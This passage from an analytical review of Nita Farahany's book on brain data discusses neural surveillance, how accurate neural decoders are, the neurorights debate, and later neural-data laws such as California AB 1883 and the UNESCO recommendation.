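Farahany agreed with him about what people will do, and told him she had added a chapter to the paperback called "Normalizing Neural Surveillance". One of her examples is from a Brussels IKEA, where people were buying limited-edition artists' rugs and reselling them on eBay for many times the price. IKEA made customers wear a headset that supposedly measured how much they loved the rug, and sold rugs only to those who scored well. Nobody objected, and according to Farahany nobody asked what would happen to the data.

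She replies to the objection that such consent often isn't free. If people can use the next generation of computers only by signing away their brain data, they face a take-it-or-leave-it contract. Spichak (2025), in *The Controversial Push for New Brain and Neurorights*, reports some evidence for this. The Neurorights Foundation, which campaigns for new rights over the brain, examined 30 user agreements for consumer devices and found that 29 gave the company enough rights over the data to sell it. Halpern expressed a similar view when Eve Bowen interviewed her for *When the Brain Becomes Data*. She said people can avoid the surveillance economy only by walling themselves off from the wider culture.

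This is a good reply where people need the device, but the IKEA customers only wanted to buy a rug. Farahany also told the Stanford audience that perhaps people who want to sell their brain data should be able to, while others have stronger privacy. This works only if people who choose stronger privacy can still buy a device. If nearly everyone accepts the standard terms, a manufacturer has little reason to offer different ones to the few who refuse.

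Farahany gave a better answer when she told Spichak that data of this kind should stay on the device that collects it and never go to an outside company. A hurried click on "I agree" would then give away much less. But the rule would also limit people's freedom to share their data, which she defends elsewhere, so she would have to decide how far she is willing to protect people from their own choices.

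### How well the machines read minds

The praise and objections so far assume that the devices work. In a three-star reader's review, *Quick Read for a Quick Overview of an Important Topic*, Waber complains that Farahany gives "too much credulity" to statements from industry and researchers and speculates too much about what might be possible. He thinks she is at her best on law and philosophy. A reader's review carries little authority, but some of the examples support his complaint. The perfume headset example relies on a press release, and the 90% accuracy figure for the Alzheimer's device comes from its manufacturer.

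Some professional reviewers were less careful than Farahany. Bailey repeated the 90% figure as fact. Halpern wrote that investigators in Dubai had used iCognative "successfully", just before quoting Farahany's word "purportedly".

J. Carlos Lara Gálvez, who directs the Chilean digital rights group Derechos Digitales, told Spichak that some of the most visible support for neurorights comes with "highly exaggerated claims" about the technology. He was referring to the wider campaign, not Farahany's book. Farahany has made a similar complaint about the preambles to American laws on neural data.

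Hank Greely, a Stanford law professor who encouraged Farahany through every chapter, thinks how much mind-reading technology changes depends on its accuracy. He told the audience at Stanford Law School that people already read one another's minds all the time, mostly from faces and body language, but do it badly. In studies, mock jurors detected lies 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A few scored 80%, but their scores did not predict how well they did when researchers tested them again six months later. By contrast, about 40 studies of lie detection with fMRI have found accuracy of roughly 80 to 85%.

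Suppose there is a 10% chance that a witness is lying, and that each method is equally accurate with liars and honest people. If a juror with 54% accuracy decides that she is lying, the chance rises to about 12%. If a scanner with 85% accuracy gives the same result, the chance rises to about 39%. The scanner provides far more information than the juror, but the witness is still more likely to be honest than not. Greely has a similar worry that a court has to decide whether one particular person is in pain or lying, and that knowing this is true of 85% of people with a similar scan is not enough.

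Greely attributed some of the scanners' errors to differences between individual brains. Farahany had just told an audience member that these differences are becoming less of an obstacle. In April 2023 Alex Huth's laboratory in Austin, Texas, reported that a language decoder trained on one person did no better than chance on another. The researchers told Farahany that a decoder that worked across people was probably years away. By July, she said, Huth had called to say they had one that needed only a little training data from each new person. This supports her view that the field is moving quickly, though the method still depended on an fMRI scanner and a cooperative volunteer.

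Greely also pointed out that parents and teachers try to change minds every day, and that infants never consent to it. Farahany's answer draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who held that acting freely means being able to act in line with one's intentions. She wants the law to count influence as manipulation only if it overrides that ability and harms the person. A video feed designed to defeat users' self-control might qualify, but an ordinary advertisement wouldn't. She admits that this definition excludes some influence she considers morally wrong.

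Greely nonetheless supports her call for early action. He said that a technology is easiest to regulate before companies depend on it, but that people also know least about it then. He has not yet seen a product that will get everyone to wear a sensor, though he suggested that a thought-controlled television might.

### A new right or the old ones?

Years before the book appeared, scholars disagreed about whether the brain needs rights of its own. Ienca and Andorno (2017), in *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology*, argued that existing rights might not be enough and proposed four more: cognitive liberty, mental privacy, mental integrity and psychological continuity. *A Critical Perspective on NeuroRights* (2021) argues instead that most legal systems already protect privacy, consent and integrity, and that broadly worded new rights would do little to regulate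 the technology. It recommends training judges to apply the existing rights and writing detailed rules, rather than adding new rights. According to *Chile's 2021 constitutional neurorights amendment* (2026), the dominant view in the literature is that established rights already cover most foreseeable cases.

Spichak asked Farahany and several of her opponents about this. Susie Alegre, a human rights lawyer who wrote *Freedom to Think*, fears that anyone who calls for a new right admits that the old ones don't apply, which gives companies "a kind of a free pass". She would test existing rights in court first. Liz Throssell, a spokesperson for the UN Human Rights Office, said that the existing framework addresses privacy and autonomy, and that adding or amending rights takes a long time. The legal scholar Jan Christoph Bublitz had accused the neurorights proposal of "rights inflationism" and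 of treating the brain as more special than it is.

Farahany's version avoids some of these objections. She doesn't want a new treaty, so Throssell's point about delay applies less to her. Her proposed general comment would also describe cognitive liberty as implicit in rights that states have already accepted, which should reassure Alegre. But Farahany also calls the right new and says no existing law gives people control over their brains, and a company's lawyer could quote her on both points. Her position would be safer if she argued that the right already exists and that courts have yet to apply it.

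In August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to erase the brain data it had collected from a former senator, and campaigners celebrated the ruling as a victory for Chile's 2021 constitutional amendment on brain data. The Chilean law professors Danielle Zaror Miralles and Pablo Contreras argued that the amendment was irrelevant because ordinary data protection law already covered the case. If they are right, Alegre's approach works in countries with strong data protection laws. The United States has no general data protection law, so the gap Farahany describes is real there, though the general comment she proposes wouldn't fill it by itself.

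Farahany largely shares Bublitz's objection to treating the brain as special. She told Spichak that any biometric data deserves more protection if someone uses it to infer a person's mental state, whether or not it comes from the brain. Greely gave the Stanford audience the example of a start-up that tried to detect depression and mania from how people swiped and tapped on their phones. A right as broad as Farahany's would cover this, unlike one limited to brain recordings, but a judge would still need detailed rules to decide which inferences from a swipe are lawful.

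## Which of its predictions have held up?

Farahany put few dates on her forecasts, but enough has happened since March 2023 to judge most of them.

### Wristbands, earbuds and the market

Farahany expected in the book that neural interfaces would become the "universal controller" for people's devices, and her best evidence was Meta's purchase of CTRL-labs. The purchase led to the Neural Band, an EMG wristband that Meta began selling in September 2025. It comes with Meta's $799 Ray-Ban Display glasses and lets the wearer control them with small finger movements. In The Record's *What brain privacy will look like in the age of neurotech*, an interview from soon after Meta introduced the band, Farahany recalled Mark Zuckerberg typing with it at perhaps 45 to 50 words a minute. CTRL-labs had already demonstrated 40, so most of the progress since then has been in turning the demonstration into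 a product.

Other companies are following. According to *All the World's Neural Data, No Common Rule*, a May 2026 advisory from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, devices that read brain and muscle signals now ship to consumers at commercial scale. But a universal controller would have to replace the keyboard and the touchscreen, and a band that mainly steers a pair of glasses is far from doing that. The prediction has partly held up, though for EMG rather than EEG, which is far more revealing.

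Farahany told The Record that buyers will at first be able to choose a device without neural sensors, but won't by the second or third generation, just as nobody can now buy an Apple Watch without a heart rate sensor. Her worry about forced consent depends on that choice disappearing, which hasn't happened yet.

Mainstream earbuds also do not have EEG yet. Emotiv sells earbuds with EEG sensors, but it is a specialist company. Apple received approval in 2023 for a patent on earbuds with built-in electrodes, according to JMIR, a publisher of medical journals. In 2026, *科技巨头想收割你的大脑*, a feature on the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网), still described Apple and Meta as applying for patents on such products or developing them.

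The book also put the neurotechnology market at $21 billion by 2026. Farahany soon cited a lower projection in *Beyond neural data* (Magee, Ienca and Farahany, 2024), in which the market grows from $9.8 billion in 2022 to $17.1 billion in 2026, or about 15% a year. Another six years at that rate would bring it to about $39 billion, close to the forecast of more than $38 billion by 2032 in CSIS's *When Thought Becomes Data*. The book's number therefore looks too high, though all of these are projections. Such totals usually include medical implants and hospital equipment, so even an accurate one would be a poor measure of how many people wear brain sensors.

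### Was it mind reading after all?

Farahany withdrew the book's assurance about mind reading because of a "startlingly accurate" study that used GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018. She didn't name the study in the 2024 interview in Duke Law's Judicature, but her description fits a decoder study that Jerry Tang, Alex Huth and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin published in Nature Neuroscience in May 2023.

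Three volunteers each listened to 16 hours of spoken stories in an fMRI scanner. The researchers used each person's scans to train a model that predicted how that person's brain would respond to any string of words. To decode a new scan, the program used GPT-1 to generate several ways the sentence might continue and the model to predict the brain response to each. It kept the candidates whose predicted responses best matched the real scan, then extended them by another word. This indirect method was necessary because blood oxygen rises and falls over about ten seconds, so a single image can reflect more than 20 words.

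The decoder recovered the gist but seldom the exact wording. When a speaker said she didn't have her driver's license yet, it produced "She has not even started to learn to drive yet". More than 90% of its output was wrong when scored word by word, but when scored by similarity of meaning, it beat chance at 72 to 82% of the moments tested. It also worked, less well, on stories that people imagined telling, though volunteers could defeat it by silently naming animals or telling themselves a different story. These results are impressive, but they fall short of Farahany's description of the decoder as decoding "literally whole sentences or paragraphs" of thought.

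Implants have come closer. A University of California team decoded a paralysed patient's attempts to speak at 78 words a minute, about half the speed of ordinary conversation, and used the result to drive an animated face. In August 2025, Erin Kunz, Frank Willett and colleagues at Stanford reported in Cell that they had decoded sentences which people with paralysis only imagined saying, with up to 74% accuracy from a vocabulary of 125,000 words. In one test the participants counted shapes on a screen, and the implant picked up some of the numbers although nobody had asked them to say the numbers, even silently. The researchers then made the decoder ignore inner speech until the person thought of a password, which it recognised more than 98% of the time.

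This is the clearest case so far of a machine intercepting what Farahany means by a thought, and the absolute right to freedom of thought would cover it. But it required brain surgery and volunteers who wanted the device to work.

The results for sensors outside the skull are much weaker. In February 2025 Jarod Lévy and colleagues at Meta recorded 35 volunteers as they typed sentences and tried to work out the letters from their brain activity. With magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic field with a large machine in a shielded room, the team got 32% of the characters wrong. With EEG they got 67% wrong, even though the volunteers were in a laboratory and moving their fingers to type each letter.

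Some experts make stronger claims about consumer devices. Szoszkiewicz and Yuste write in *Mental privacy* that devices measuring signals at the scalp can infer inner language, emotion and sexual orientation, but "can infer" covers any result that reliably beats guessing. Legal commentary also sometimes confuses different methods. Antonopoulos writes in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* that neural implants are becoming capable of reading thoughts, but he links to the Texas study, which used a scanner.

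For earbuds and headbands, the book's original caution has held up better than Farahany's withdrawal of it. She seems to have partly returned to that caution, telling The Record that she expects simple EEG sensors to decode "a lot", but not every thought.

### At work

Chapter 2 presented brain monitoring at work as having already arrived. In August 2026 the news organisation CalMatters investigated how far it had spread, in an article that LAist republished as *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?* Its reporter wrote that few Californians had used the technology and many had probably never heard of it. SmartCap, now owned by Hitachi, still sells its fatigue monitors for trucking and mining. Emotiv said that the software company SAP had used its devices to personalise training, Dell to schedule breaks, and the property firm JLL to study office layouts. One of its executives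 described all three projects as experiments.

Farahany conceded to CalMatters that brain data currently reveals less about workers than their keystrokes, social media activity or heart rate do. Her chapter "Your Brain at Work" was right about fatigue monitoring in dangerous jobs, but in offices the practice has hardly got beyond trials. Alexander Kies, who studies workplace neurotechnology at RWTH Aachen University, expects it to spread as Farahany feared, with employers using it first to monitor fatigue and later to make management decisions.

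There is even less new evidence about governments' use of the technology. The story of Chinese workers sent home because of readings from their hats was already in the book, and CalMatters still introduces it with "reportedly". 虎嗅网's feature uses the Dubai murder case, which is also from the book. These accounts don't show that police and security services have widely adopted the technology since 2023.

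California has nonetheless legislated. In 2025 lawmakers removed brain data from a bill on automated decisions at work to win enough votes, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill anyway. On 30 September 2026, the last day he could act, he signed Assembly Bill 1883. He also signed several worker protection bills that day, after unions had said that the bills would affect their support for a presidential run (Johnson, *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, 2026). The final text of Assembly Bill 1883 forbids employers to use AI surveillance tools to collect neural data or infer a worker's emotional state (GovBuddy, *AB 1883*, 2026). Employers may still use surveillance tools to ensure safety, and some aviation and defence work is narrowly exempt. The law should take effect in January 2027.

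The law comes close to Farahany's own test for the workplace. By default, employers can't use brain data even with a worker's signed consent, though a trucking company could still use a cap that detects fatigue. The law would also forbid the boss in her best example from learning that an employee is happy with a 2% raise, whether he used earbuds or a camera. Farahany would require employers to discard the raw recording, but the law's safety exception doesn't. The ban is stricter than her test in having no exception for volunteers, so it seems to rule out the short experiments in office design that she recommends.

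Enforcement may be the weak point. Successive drafts in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026) show that lawmakers dropped a provision allowing employees to sue, so the Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor must bring the case. The penalty is at most $500 per violation, though a court can add punitive damages, while the boss in Farahany's example saved up to $4,000 a year.

The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described the practices that an earlier version of the bill targeted, including collecting neural data, as "particularly invasive and scientifically questionable". This is a sounder basis for a ban than a fear of mind reading, because it still holds if the readings are meaningless, so legislators didn't need to believe that the devices work.

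### Could companies sell brain data?

Farahany's claim that no law stopped companies from selling brain data was too broad even when she made it. Chile had amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the data derived from it. European data protection law already applied to brain recordings that could be linked to a person, though it did not always treat them as sensitive data, which gets extra protection.

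The Chilean case shows what companies could do elsewhere. Guido Girardi, the former senator, used Emotiv's headset under a free licence and couldn't see his own recordings. Emotiv kept recordings in its cloud even after users deleted their accounts, and its privacy policy allowed it to share his for purposes he hadn't specifically approved. José M. Muñoz, who had reviewed Farahany's book for Science and contributed to a brief supporting Girardi, gives these details in his essay *Govern neurodata by how it’s used, not where it’s from* (The Transmitter, 2026). Emotiv replied that users sign consent forms and that it anonymises data before any research, according to Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site.

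Farahany was largely right about the United States. The Federal Trade Commission could pursue a company that deceived its customers, but a company that disclosed its terms could generally sell the data. *Safeguarding Brain Data*, the Neurorights Foundation's April 2024 survey of 30 consumer companies, found that two-thirds allowed themselves to share data with third parties. According to 虎嗅网, two already sold it. Magee and colleagues read the privacy policies of 17 makers of brain-computer interfaces, virtual reality headsets and fitness wearables, and found that only Apple explicitly stated that it encrypted biometric data so that its own staff couldn't read it. Such surveys mostly show what companies may do with the data, and provide much less evidence of what they have done.

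Some states have since passed laws to protect neural data. In 2024 Colorado began requiring companies to get consent before they collect it. California's law of the same year protects consumers less, since they must opt out, but it also covers employees, as Cooley's *Unlocking Neural Privacy* (2025) explains. Risk Management Magazine's *State of Mind* (2026) counted four states with such laws in February, and by August CalMatters listed five: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Montana and Vermont. California's legislature also passed Assembly Bill 1542, which would have banned businesses from selling or sharing any sensitive personal information, but Governor Newsom vetoed it, as Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation* (2026) records. Farahany had told CalMatters that a sales ban would determine small companies' business model but make no difference to a large company like Meta, which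 could keep the data and use it for its own advertising.

The proposed federal MIND Act would have the Federal Trade Commission organise a report on what further powers the agency needs. Selling brain data would remain legal even if Congress passed the bill. The book's claim is now out of date in a handful of states but still roughly true in most of the country.

Farahany got an international standard, but not the one she proposed. UNESCO adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025, and she and Marcello Ienca belonged to the expert group that wrote the first draft. According to Stanford Law School's *Who Owns Digital Thoughts* (2026), the Recommendation contains no enforceable prohibitions and instead encourages governments to reform their own laws. It can influence legislators, but it can't interpret a treaty that already binds states, which is what Farahany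 wanted the Human Rights Committee to do.

### What should the law protect?

In their 2024 paper, Farahany and her co-authors argue that the new statutes protect the wrong category. Colorado's legislators justified special treatment for neural data on the grounds that it can reveal emotions and mental states. Eye movements and heart rate can reveal them too, but Colorado protects other bodily data only when it is used for identification. Farahany and her co-authors would replace "neural data" with "cognitive biometric data", which covers neural data and any other biometric or biosensor data that could be used to infer a mental state.

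They propose a four-part minimum standard for this wider category: informed consent, limits on what companies collect and why, rights to see and correct the data, and security. Most privacy laws already contain these. Of 23 jurisdictions in a survey they cite, 17 promoted informed consent, 22 limited collection, 22 gave people rights to see and correct their data, and all 23 required security. They say companies should also process raw recordings on the user's own device by default or encrypt them end to end. Meta keeps the Neural Band's data on the device, though Farahany warned The Record that it does so only "for now".

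This is a considerable change from the book's principle of letting data flow and punishing misuse. Consent and limits on collection are the standard tools of the privacy law she had criticised. The change makes sense, because misuse is hard to detect and a company can't misuse data it never collected.

Daniel Solove, a privacy scholar at George Washington University, thinks a wider category won't be enough. In *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind* (2026), he accepts that protecting neural data is necessary but calls it "far from sufficient". He notes that many definitions cover only the central nervous system. A law with such a definition would probably miss Meta's wristband, though California's and Colorado's laws include the peripheral nerves. His larger objection is that AI can infer a great deal about people's minds from data that has nothing to do with nerves. In *The AI Inference Problem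 in Privacy Law* (2026), he adds that when AI can infer sensitive facts from combinations of ordinary ones, deciding which data counts as sensitive becomes "nearly impossible".

This applies to Farahany's proposal as well as to the statutes. Suppose an employer uses calendars and messages to predict who will join a union. Her definition doesn't cover this because no biosensor is involved, yet the employer has learned exactly what she fears a headset would reveal. Her remark that keystrokes now reveal more than brain data supports Solove's side of the argument. Ienca, her co-author, has a related worry about combining the two kinds of data. He says in a Nature article by Liam Drew, excerpted in Law in Action, that adding neural data is "like giving steroids to the existing data economy".

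In The Transmitter, Muñoz proposes regulating how people use the data, wherever it comes from. He is concerned about neuroscientists, who must collect and share recordings under definitions that vary from state to state. Under a rule about use, a laboratory could study a recording that an employer couldn't use in hiring. Of the three positions, this is the closest to Farahany's in 2023. California's workplace law in effect combines both approaches, since it bans collecting neural data, a rule about the source, and inferring emotions from any data, a rule about use.

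Girardi's case suggests why rules about how brain data is used may not be enough on their own. He won because Emotiv had kept his recordings and reserved the right to share them without his specific consent, and he didn't have to show that anyone had used them to harm him. Under a law that punished only harmful uses, he would have had to wait for an injury that he might never have discovered.
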